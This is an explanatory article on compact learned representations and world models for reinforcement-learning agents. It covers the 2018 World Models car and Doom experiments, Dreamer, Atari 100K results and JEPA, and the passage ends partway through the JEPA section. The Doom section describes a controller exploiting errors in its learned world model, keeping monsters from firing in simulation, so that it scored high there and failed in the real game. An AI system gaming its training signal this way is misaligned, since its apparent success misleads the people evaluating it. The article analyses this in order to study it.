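# Low-dimensional learned world representations as a route to sample-efficient and generalising agents

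## What an agent's representation is and what "low-dimensional" means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, usually to obtain reward. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a robot arm guided by a camera. Cameras and screens deliver thousands of numbers at every moment, but the next action often depends on only a few facts, such as where a ball is and how fast it is moving. Many researchers therefore argue that an agent should first learn a compact internal description of its surroundings, called a representation or latent state, and then learn to act on that description. They expect this to bring sample efficiency, meaning that the agent reaches a given performance with little interaction or few demonstrations, and generalisation, meaning that it performs well in situations or tasks it did not meet in training. Other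 researchers doubt that a separate first stage helps enough to justify the extra work, and let the agent learn its features within each task.

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to psychological theories of mental models and to Marvin Minsky's work on knowledge "frames" in the 1970s.

### A car that steers from pictures

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that drives a simulated car along a winding track. At every time step the agent receives a colour image of 64×64 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the image is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, called the observation.

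The state is the full set of facts that determines what can happen next: the car's position, heading and speed, and the shape of the road. An observation usually reveals only part of it. A single frame does not show speed, for instance, so designers often give the agent several recent frames at once or add a network with memory. The action is what the car does at that step (steer, accelerate, brake), and the reward is a number the environment returns, such as one point for each new stretch of road.

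Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Its standard formal setting, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the return,

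$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The Q-function, a kind of value function, gives the total future reward to expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. If Q is 40 for steering left and 12 for going straight just before a left bend, the car should steer left. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy can therefore follow that policy by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

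Imitation learning does not use reward. A person drives, the computer records each frame with the person's action, and a network learns to produce the same action from the same frame. The scarce resource is hours of human driving.

In both kinds of learning, the designer can split the agent into an encoder and a policy. The encoder is a network that turns the observation into a representation, a list of numbers $z$, and the policy picks the action from $z$ alone. Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment, or its representation, changes after an action. Zidan and colleagues describe how the term often means just a learned transition rule plus a reward predictor in reinforcement learning, while elsewhere people apply it to general-purpose simulators. An agent with a world model can plan, which means comparing the futures that the model predicts for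 different actions. An encoder can be useful without a world model, and much of the disagreement in the field is about whether it benefits from one.

### Why raw images cost so much experience

At the start of training, the encoder's weights are random, so its features are meaningless. The policy acts on them, drives badly and collects little reward. That reward is the only signal for correcting both the policy and the encoder, and modern encoders have many weights. A low reward also doesn't show whether the encoder misrepresented the road, or represented it correctly and the policy turned the wrong way.

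*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harder it is to learn from images than from the true physical state (joint angles, speeds and so on). The researchers trained the same algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on six simulated control tasks, once from each kind of input. Scores run up to 1,000.

| Task | Training episodes | Score from images | Score from true state |
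|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | 1,000 | 645 | 945 |
| Walk (two-legged figure) | 1,000 | 33 | 974 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 2,000 | 593 | 981 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 2,000 | 758 | 860 |
| Reach a target (two-joint arm) | 2,500 | 121 | 953 |
| Run (cheetah-like figure) | 3,000 | 366 | 836 |

The physics, the reward and the learning rule are the same in both columns, so the gap comes from perception. Yarats and colleagues concluded that a compact state representation is the key to efficient learning from images.

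A year later, *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) qualified that conclusion by tracing much of the trouble to overfitting. When Soft Actor-Critic was trained from pixels, larger encoders did worse. Training on slightly altered copies of the images made encoders of every size do about equally well, with no extra learning objective and no world model. These two results, both old for this field, establish that perception is the part that takes the most data. They leave open whether learning a representation in advance is the right way to address this.

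### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

People who call a representation low-dimensional, or compact, may have any of three quantities in mind, and the three can come apart.

"Low-dimensional" can refer to the length of the vector. If the car's encoder turns 12,288 numbers into 32, the vector is 384 times shorter than the input. The designer fixes this length before training, and it sets only an upper limit on what the agent can use.

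Another measure is the number of tokens, the units of input to a transformer, which is the type of network behind language models and many recent world models. Transformers compare every token with every other, so their computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compressed each image into 8 tokens of 16 bits each, or 128 bits, where an established method uses 784 tokens. On a navigation task, the resulting world model planned about 40 times faster than the 784-token version with comparable accuracy. The compression deliberately discards texture and lighting, on the assumption that planning depends on which objects are present and where. A model with few tokens can still use long vectors. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses about 200 times fewer tokens than a rival built on pretrained image features,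 but the network that produces its single vector per frame works with 192 numbers per token.

The remaining quantity is the effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions a set of representations really uses. Suppose an encoder turns each of 10,000 frames into 512 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the resulting points vary and ranks them by their share of the total variance. Suppose 20 directions have a variance of 1 each and the other 492 have 0.001 each, for a total of 20.492. The first 19 directions account for 92.7% of the total and the first 20 for 97.6%. If the effective dimension is defined as the smallest number of directions that explain 95% of the variance, it is 20. All 512 numbers may still change from frame to frame, because each is a different mixture of the same 20 underlying quantities, plus a little noise.

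An effective dimension means little without the rule that produced it. *PCAE* (2026), a method for estimating dimension, gives 99% as an example threshold, and at 99% the same made-up data have an effective dimension of 308. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) count the directions needed to reach 99% of the sum of the singular values, which for features that average zero are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots increases the small directions' share of the total, so their rule would give 501 for these data. Even with this generous count, they found only 20 to 100 active directions among 512 in networks that learned Atari games from a fixed dataset.

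Counting principal components can also overstate the number of dimensions when the structure is curved. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) describes a pendulum's state encoded in 8 numbers. Angle and speed describe that state completely, and methods that allow for curvature found about 2 dimensions. Two principal components held only about 90% of the variance, because an angle wraps round and the encoder had laid it out along a curve. Counting the components needed to hold 95% of the variance would have given at least 3.

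Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) give a cleaner example in *Sensorimotor World Models*. They trained an encoder, without any reward, on actions and 64×64 colour images of a single dot that the actions moved. The encoder's output had 64 numbers, but two directions carried practically all the variance. A grid of dot positions mapped to a near-square grid in the output. Each image contained 12,288 numbers, yet the effective dimension of the representation was 2, matching the dot's horizontal and vertical coordinates.

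Directions with little variance can still matter for the task, though. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) found that learned codes for three simple control tasks lay mostly near a two-dimensional surface, while those for a task with a robot arm and a cube had richer structure. In Push-T, one of the three simple tasks, the agent pushes a block into a target pose, so it must track the block's position and angle as well as the pusher's position to plan well. A two-dimensional surface cannot represent all of these, so some of the information the agent needs must lie in directions with little variance.

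The number of dimensions an agent uses is therefore not necessarily the number it needs. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested how many it needs. They inserted a fixed projection between the encoder and the rest of the agent that let only $k$ numbers through, and varied $k$. The encoder's output had 256 or 512 numbers in the larger benchmarks. Two numbers were enough for the classic small control problems, and one to three for miniature Atari-style games. On full Atari games and simulated robots, learning failed when $k$ was too small and recovered fully past a modest threshold that depended on the task. A single agent that learned ten robot-arm tasks did slightly better with 24 numbers than with no restriction. Only the game experiments started from images. The robots received short lists of physical measurements, which people had already made compact.

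A low effective dimension can also be a sign that training is going wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that scores generally fell as the number of active directions fell during training, and attributed this to the way Q-learning trains a network on its own earlier estimates. Todorov and Sabatelli found a weaker link. Their unrestricted agents learned well with a low effective dimension, but when learning broke down, the dimension usually dropped sharply too. In the extreme case, called representation collapse, the encoder gives nearly the same output for every input. The representation then has the lowest possible dimension but is useless, so a low dimension helps only if the remaining directions hold what the task requires.

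### Sufficiency

A representation is sufficient for a task if an agent can compute the best action from it. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make this precise by requiring that the best policy be the same in any two states that share a representation. Their example is a self-driving car whose representation omits the colour of the traffic light. The policy cannot distinguish red from green, so further training on top of that representation cannot teach the car to stop at the right time.

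On a straight road, full throttle is best for the car whether it is 10 metres or 500 metres from the finish, so a representation that merges these two states passes the first test. But the expected future reward differs between them, so an agent that learns by estimating values has to fit one number to two different values. Rakelly and colleagues therefore also define a stricter condition, sufficiency for the Q-function, which requires states with the same representation to have the same value for every action. This condition guarantees that Q-learning eventually converges to the best policy, but not that it does so quickly.

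Sufficiency is relative to a set of tasks. A code that drops the billboards is sufficient for driving but not for counting advertisements. A sufficient representation need not be compact, since one that keeps every fact about the state is sufficient for every task. Designers want a balance, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), because too much information slows learning and too little makes the best policy unreachable.

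Whether an encoder can learn a sufficient code without seeing any reward depends on its training objective. Rakelly and colleagues proved results for three popular objectives, assuming ideal data and unlimited modelling power. Training the encoder so that the current code and the action together are as informative as possible about the next code produces a code that is sufficient for any reward, but that code keeps everything predictable, relevant or not. If the objective leaves out the action, the code can be insufficient, and in their four-state counterexample the agent gets half the achievable return. The code can also be insufficient if the encoder keeps only what helps to identify which action the agent took between two moments, because a reward can depend on things outside the agent's control.

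The traffic light is one example. Ivashkov and colleagues show the same effect in a case where it helps. When they added a second dot that moved at random, their encoder, which learned partly by identifying actions, ignored it. They count this as filtering out a distraction, which it was for their tasks, but the same filter would be dangerous if the second dot were a pedestrian.

### Transfer and distribution shift

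Transfer means reusing something learned in one task or place in another. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a driving agent that learns in cities A and B and then drives in cities C and D with little or no further training. For transfer, an engineer may start from a pretrained representation, an encoder already trained on other data, and either freeze it (leave it unchanged) or fine-tune it (train it further on the new task). When learning from scratch, the encoder instead starts from random weights and is trained only on the task's own data.

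Distribution shift is a difference between training and test conditions, such as rain, new road markings or a slightly lower camera. The best action may stay the same even though the image's 12,288 numbers are quite different. An encoder helps only if it maps the new images to codes that the policy already handles well.

### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the case for compact representations share one chain of reasoning, and it needs every link.

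1. *The world varies in few relevant ways.* A frame has 12,288 numbers, but the driver needs the car's position, heading and speed and the road ahead. The dot experiments and the projection tests support this for simple simulations. Evidence from cluttered real scenes is harder to get, and advocates often appeal to people instead, as Kim and colleagues do when they write that humans navigate by compact mental representations. The dispute over how far the comparison with people carries starts here.

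2. *An encoder can find those ways without reward.* Frames and actions are plentiful, so perception need not wait for the trickle of reward. Researchers disagree about whether the encoder should learn by predicting images or by predicting its own representations. Those who favour learning features within the task reject the step itself, because only the task shows which details matter. Ha and Schmidhuber conceded part of the point: their encoder, trained without reward, reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of a shooting game, which was of no use to the player.

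3. *A small policy on top needs little data.* With perception settled, reward has only a small network left to train. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this can fail badly even with a good representation, and the theoretical dispute concerns the conditions under which it holds. A second dispute, an experimental one, concerns the cause of the savings that researchers do observe: small size, the training in prediction, or planning with the world model.

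4. *The encoder serves many tasks.* The cost of learning to see is then paid once and spread over every later task. This step carries most of the economic weight, and the dispute over whether pretrained features help in unfamiliar conditions is about it. The comparison with people bears on it as well, since an adult who learns a new game in minutes brings decades of seeing and moving to the first attempt.

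## The case for a small learned model of the environment

Ha and Schmidhuber built their driving agent around the idea that an agent can learn to see without reward and then needs very little reward to learn to act. They start from the credit assignment problem, in which reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it and the learning algorithm has to work out which actions deserve the credit. Because this signal is so weak, an algorithm can find good weights for a small network but struggles with millions of them. At the time, model-free agents (which learn to act without a world model) therefore usually had between a thousand and a million weights, although large recurrent networks could represent far more about a scene and its history.

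Prediction avoids this bottleneck because every recorded frame shows what the model should have predicted from the frame before it. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, can therefore adjust millions of weights efficiently. Ha and Schmidhuber put nearly all of the agent's weights in a world model, which they trained on recorded frames and actions without reward, and left a tiny controller (their word for the policy) to learn from reward. "Small" here describes the controller and the code it reads, as the world model was large by the standards of reinforcement learning in 2018.

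The design goes back to 1990, when Schmidhuber's *Making the World Differentiable* used a recurrent network as an agent's internal model of its environment. Ha and Schmidhuber describe their system as a simplified test of ideas from papers published between 1990 and 2015. Unlike the early systems, theirs predicts a range of possible futures instead of a single one and uses evolutionary search to train the controller. Both differences affect the results below.

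### From 12,288 numbers to 867 weights

The researchers let the car take random actions for 10,000 episodes, each on a newly generated track, and recorded every frame and action. They then trained the agent's three parts one after another.

A variational autoencoder learns to compress single frames. Its encoder passes the 64×64 colour image through four convolutional layers and outputs 32 means and 32 standard deviations. These define 32 normal distributions, and the code $z$ is a random draw from them. A decoder then produces an approximation of the image from $z$. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, plus a penalty that grows as the 32 distributions move away from a standard normal distribution. The penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry and makes the system more robust to the slightly unrealistic codes that the predictive network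 produces later. The autoencoder has 4,348,547 weights. Critics have argued that training it to rebuild images wastes capacity.

A recurrent network then learns how codes follow one another. At each step it reads the current code and action and updates a memory vector $h$ of 256 numbers, from which it predicts the next code. It models the distribution

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

by combining five bell curves, together called a mixture, for each of the 32 numbers. Each curve needs a weight, a centre and a width, so the network outputs 32 × 5 × 3 = 480 numbers per step. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster deciding to shoot, where a single bell curve would settle on a meaningless average. The recurrent network has 422,368 weights.

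The controller is one linear formula:

$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$$

The controller takes 32 + 256 = 288 numbers as input and outputs three, for steering, acceleration and braking. It has 288 × 3 = 864 weights and 3 offsets, or 867 parameters in total. The world model has about 5,500 times as many.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that works well for up to a few thousand weights. In each generation, the algorithm draws 64 candidate sets of weights from a probability distribution. Each candidate drives 16 random tracks, and its average score is its fitness. The algorithm then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better candidates. It needs only the total score of each episode, so it doesn't have to assign credit to single actions. However, it can't handle a big network, which is why most of the parameters are in the world model and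 the controller is small.

### What the predictive memory added

The benchmark counts as solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 consecutive tracks. Ha and Schmidhuber compared three controllers on the same learned code, both with each other and with results that others had reported.

| Agent | Weights in the controller | Average score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (model-free) | | 343 ± 18 |
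| A3C, continuous actions (model-free) | | 591 ± 45 |
| A3C, discrete actions (model-free) | | 652 ± 10 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | | 838 ± 11 |
| Frame code $z$ only, linear controller | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| Frame code $z$ only, one hidden layer | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| Frame code $z$ and memory $h$, linear controller | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

With the frame code alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer of 40 units helped, but the agent still fell well short of the threshold, even though its controller had more weights than the full agent's. Adding the memory vector instead raised the mean score past the threshold and cut the spread between tracks to 21 points, from 251 with the frame code alone. The same agent averaged 900.46 over a larger test of 1,024 tracks, so the margin was thin.

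Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the gain to prediction, because $h$ holds what the network needs to forecast the next code. That is plausible, but $h$ also summarises earlier frames and actions, so the gain could come from memory (of the car's speed, for instance). Training a controller on the last few frame codes together would have separated the two explanations, but they did not do this. In all of these runs, the agent chooses each action directly from $z$ and $h$, without planning.

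### Training inside the model

If a world model is good enough, a controller could learn inside it and use the real environment only at the end. Ha and Schmidhuber tried this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player moves left or right to survive. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

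The model used a code of 64 numbers and a recurrent network with 512 units. The controller received the code and both of the network's memory vectors, so it had 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 weights for its single output. The network also learned to predict whether the player dies in the next frame. Because it predicted both the next state and when the game ended, it could replace the game during training, and the evolution strategy ran entirely on sequences of codes that the network generated.

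The temperature, $\tau$, determined whether this worked. It controls how much randomness goes into each draw of the next code. When $\tau$ is low, the draws stay close to the most likely outcome. Raising $\tau$ above 1 makes unlikely outcomes more frequent than the network predicts.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
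| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent moving at random survived 210 steps in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard survived 820. The policy that scored 2,086 in the model, close to the maximum, did slightly worse in the real game than random movement. A policy trained at $\tau$ = 1.15 beat the leaderboard entry without any training in the real game, although its scores varied very widely.

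The low-temperature rows reflect two different failures. At $\tau$ = 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did, because the network could not jump to the branch of its mixture in which a fireball forms, so the controller learned nothing about dodging. The second failure is what people usually mean by exploiting a model. In early experiments the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. This still happened occasionally at $\tau$ = 1.0.

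A little notation shows why such policies turn up. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true score of a policy $\pi$, and let

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

be its score in the model, where $e(\pi)$ is the model's error for that policy. The evolution strategy sees only $\hat{J}$. It favours policies with a high true score and policies with a large error in their favour, and has no means of telling them apart. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find the errors.

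Ha and Schmidhuber add two reasons why their own set-up was vulnerable. The world model was trained only on the behaviour of a random player, so a controller that improves soon reaches situations for which there is little training data. The controller also reads the network's memory directly. This is something like giving a player access to the game engine's internal variables instead of only the screen, and the controller could learn which movements push those variables into a convenient state.

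Their remedy was to make the model noisier than the game. A trick that relies on one precise flaw tends to fail when the next state varies at random, while real dodging still works. Too much noise makes the game too hard to learn, as the row for $\tau = 1.30$ suggests. Scores inside the model fell steadily as $\tau$ rose, while real scores rose and then fell, so choosing the temperature requires testing in the real game.

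Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) found another source of useful noise. In *Simple, Good, Fast*, they built a world model for Atari games that predicts a single future and has no recurrent memory. They trained it on randomly altered copies of the images, intending the alterations to protect against the model's errors as Ha and Schmidhuber's randomness did. Without the alterations, performance was poor in all five games they tested.

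### How much real play the results cost

People often cite this work as evidence for sample efficiency, so it is worth counting the episodes. For the car, the world model needed 10,000 random episodes. The controller then learned on the real track. Each generation took 64 × 16 = 1,024 episodes, and the agent passed 900 points after 1,800 generations:

$$1{,}800 \times 64 \times 16 = 1{,}843{,}200 \text{ episodes}$$

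The controller, which has 867 weights, thus used about 184 times as many real episodes as the world model. Tests of the best candidate every 25 generations added roughly 74,000 more. An episode can last 1,000 frames, so the total may approach two billion frames. The car experiment shows that a good representation lets a very small controller drive well, but not that it lets the controller learn from reward in few episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber's claim is likewise about a compact and simple policy.

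The Doom experiment is better evidence. Its only training data from the real game were 10,000 episodes of random play, averaging about 210 steps each. That is roughly 2.1 million steps, or 17 hours at the game's speed. However, Ha and Schmidhuber did not train a model-free agent on the same amount of play, so the result shows that an agent can learn inside a model, but not how much experience this saves.

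Training a world model on data from random behaviour works only where that behaviour reveals enough of the environment. In harder games, an agent reaches some places only after it has learned to act well. For these cases, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent collects data with its current controller, retrains the world model on all the data so far, improves the controller inside the model, and repeats. They tested this on a pendulum. After one round, the model predicted an upright pendulum poorly because random pushes rarely swing it up, but after 20 rounds its predictions had improved.

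### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents made that loop work at scale. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented DreamerV2, the first agent to reach human-level scores on the 55-game Atari benchmark with a policy that learned only inside a separately trained world model. It used 200 million frames per game, which is a lot of experience. The current generation for learning from live interaction is DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*).

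DreamerV3's world model has the same two ingredients as the 2018 system, a code for the current frame and a recurrent memory, but it trains them together:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ stores information about the past. The encoder $q$ produces the code $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the new observation $x_t$, while the predictor $p$ estimates the same code from $h_t$ alone. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

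The model must keep enough information in $z_t$ to rebuild the observation and predict the reward, but it must also bring $p$ close to $q$, and these aims can conflict. Hafner and colleagues train the predictor to match the encoder at full weight and the encoder to be predictable at a tenth of that weight. They switch off both loss terms when the gap between the two distributions is below 1.44 bits, because otherwise the model could make its codes perfectly predictable by putting no information in them (representation collapse).

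The policy, which the researchers call the actor, learns in imagination as follows.

1. The algorithm takes a moment from the agent's stored experience and encodes it.
2. The actor picks an action, the memory advances one step, and the predictor supplies the next code in place of a real frame. No image is involved.
3. After 16 such steps the algorithm has a short imagined sequence of states and predicted rewards.
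4. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, including the last, so that rewards beyond the sixteenth step still count.
5. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to better returns than the critic expected.

The target for the critic mixes imagined rewards with its own estimates $v_t$:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big)$$

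Here $c_t$ is the prediction that the episode continues, and $\lambda$ sets how much the algorithm relies on the imagined future rather than the critic's estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. A 16-step rollout covers only a small part of that span, so the critic has to estimate the rest.

This arrangement also limits the damage from a flawed model. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could spend a whole episode of up to 2,100 steps inside the model. Dreamer starts each imagined sequence from a situation the agent has actually encountered and stops after 16 steps, so errors have little time to build up. Because the agent keeps playing in the real environment, trying a strategy that works only in the model also produces data that correct the model. When it plays, DreamerV3 samples actions directly from the actor without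 planning ahead.

DreamerV3's latent state is not much shorter than a raw image. In the default version, which has 200 million weights, the memory holds 8,192 numbers and the code consists of 32 discrete variables with 64 possible values each, which the network handles as 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries. The state therefore has 10,240 numbers, compared with 288 for the 2018 car model and 12,288 for a 64×64 colour image. The compression is in the code for each frame, whose 32 choices among 64 values carry at most 32 × 6 = 192 bits. That is about 500 times less than the image and in the same range as the 128 bits of Kim and colleagues' eight tokens.

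Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks. On a set of 3D maze and puzzle tasks, it beat two established model-free agents with a tenth of their experience, although those agents were not designed for data efficiency. In Minecraft, it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-made curriculum. The agents needed up to 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, while experienced players find a diamond in around 20 minutes. Every agent found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers had also made blocks faster to break, because random key presses would almost never break one at normal speed.

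Two of their side experiments bear on Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 argument. One blocked either the reward and value signals or the image-reconstruction signal from shaping the representation, on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which needs no reward. The other varied the size of the agent from 12 million to 400 million weights on two kinds of task, and larger agents scored higher with less interaction. Both results are what Ha and Schmidhuber's reasoning would lead us to expect, if a large model can learn from frames what the reward signal carries too little information to teach.

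The newest version trains without interacting with the environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data, meaning recordings made before training began. The policy practises inside the world model, as in the Doom experiment. The method needs recordings instead of interaction, so it suits domains where recordings are plentiful and trial and error is expensive.

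### Two hours of Atari

Most of the evidence on sample efficiency comes from one benchmark, Atari 100K. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, and each decision lasts four frames, which amounts to about two hours of play per game. The benchmark was introduced with SimPLe, an early agent that learned a model of its environment, which Zidan and colleagues describe. SimPLe alternated between collecting 6,400 real frames and training its policy on 16,000 imagined rollouts, and it scored 2.1 times as high as Rainbow, a strong model-free agent.

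Researchers put the games on a common scale by setting random play to 0 and average human performance to 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The overall score depends heavily on how the game scores are averaged. In Boxing, random play scores about 0 and a person about 12, so DreamerV3's 82 points become a normalised score near 7. In Freeway, it scored 0 where a person scores 30. A few games like Boxing can lift an agent's mean above 1 even if it scores below people in most games. Many researchers therefore prefer the median, or the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of results and averages the rest.

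*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported the first agent to beat the human reference on both mean and median score. The agent, EfficientZero, had a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160, and outscored people in 14 of the 26 games. DQN had reached a similar level (2.20 and 0.959) with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero plans each move by searching a tree of futures predicted by its world model. Its latent state is a 6×6 grid with 64 numbers per cell, 2,304 in all. The model must predict rewards and values correctly but need not reproduce the screen. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved on these scores.

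Agents that learn from imagined play but don't plan took longer to reach a human-level median. *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported the first to do so, an agent that outperformed people in 13 games. The agent turns each observation into a sequence of tokens and predicts the next tokens. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares DreamerV3's mean of 1.25 with 0.91 to 0.93 for recent model-free methods.

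That gap doesn't clearly favour world models, because BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") reached superhuman scores in 2023 without generating any imagined experience. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five BBF networks and averaged their value estimates to reduce noise.

| Agent | Use of the learned model | Score (human = 1) | Reported by |
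|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | Planning before each move | Mean 1.904, median 1.160 | Ye and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | Imagined practice | Mean 1.25 | *NASDAQ* |
| BBF, 39 million weights | Extra training signal only | Interquartile mean 0.84 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| BBF, widened to 210 million weights | Extra training signal only | Interquartile mean 0.72 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
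| Five combined BBF networks, 195 million weights | Extra training signal only | Interquartile mean 0.96 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |

The rows in the table can't be ranked against each other, because some report a mean and others an interquartile mean. Feigenbaum and colleagues also ran BBF with only a quarter of the updates per step at which it performs best, because they were short of computing power. EfficientZero's published results are hard to compare too. Hafner and colleagues point out that it restarts levels early, which gives it more varied data than its competitors get from the same number of steps. The table does show that an agent can play at close to human level after two hours of play without practising in a world model.

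Alongside learning from reward, BBF learns to predict its own future representations, but it uses that task only to shape its encoder. It also responds to size differently from Dreamer. Widening a single BBF network made it play worse, probably through overfitting, and extra weights helped only when they were divided among five largely independent learners. The five networks took about eight times the computing time of one, and the widened network took fourteen times. Sample efficiency on this benchmark often takes that much extra computation.

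Atari 100K also does not measure generalisation, because each agent starts from scratch in each game and is tested on that same game.

### Strong players, weak models

The fourth step of the case for compact representations needs a learned model that remains useful beyond the task it was trained on. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* with a modern version of the Doom experiment. They trained five world-model agents on Pong, froze each agent's finished world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it using that agent's own learning procedure. They then tested the new policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

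| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents were close to perfect, and every new policy lost badly. Lu and colleagues used one training run per agent, but the pattern held when they extended the test to all 26 games for four of the models (DIAMOND needed too much compute). The new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The models had produced consistent images under the policies trained alongside them, but when an independent Pong player controlled the frozen models, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

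Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent of this type never needs a reliable simulator. Its model may serve mainly to generate variations on recent experience that stay close to the current policy's behaviour, while fresh data keep correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training and continuing to train the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as the explanation predicts. TWISTER got worse by a smaller amount, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no clear pattern. Constant correction therefore accounts for part of the gap.

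If the explanation is even partly right, high scores on Atari 100K are poor evidence that an agent has learned its environment in a form that another policy could use. The agent and its model together do need less experience, but much of the model would have to be learned again for a new task.

Lu and colleagues also found one cause of the weakness. The ball in Pong covers only a handful of pixels, so a model can leave it out with almost no effect on its image error. When they added an extra penalty for errors in the region around the ball, policies trained on the frozen models' images improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models. The best policy still averaged −1.0, and the penalty required a person to identify the ball as important.

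## The case for predicting representations instead of images

Lu and colleagues kept the image error and added a correction to stop the Pong models losing the ball. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at his own company, AMI Labs, proposed a more radical answer to such problems in a 2022 position paper. He argued that a world model should predict only the representation of what comes next, not the image, so that it never has to predict anything the encoder leaves out. He called this design the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

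### What a model need not predict

In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), LeCun gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. Nobody can predict the leaves' movement in detail, and it doesn't affect how the driver should steer.

A model that predicts images must still give a value to every leaf pixel. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that if such a model makes a single prediction, training pushes it towards the average of all possible next frames, which is a blur. If a leaf is equally likely to appear in either of two places, the prediction with the smallest squared error shows a half-faded leaf in both. Language models avoid this because they can give a probability to every word in a dictionary. Dawid and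 LeCun saw no feasible way to do that for every possible video frame.

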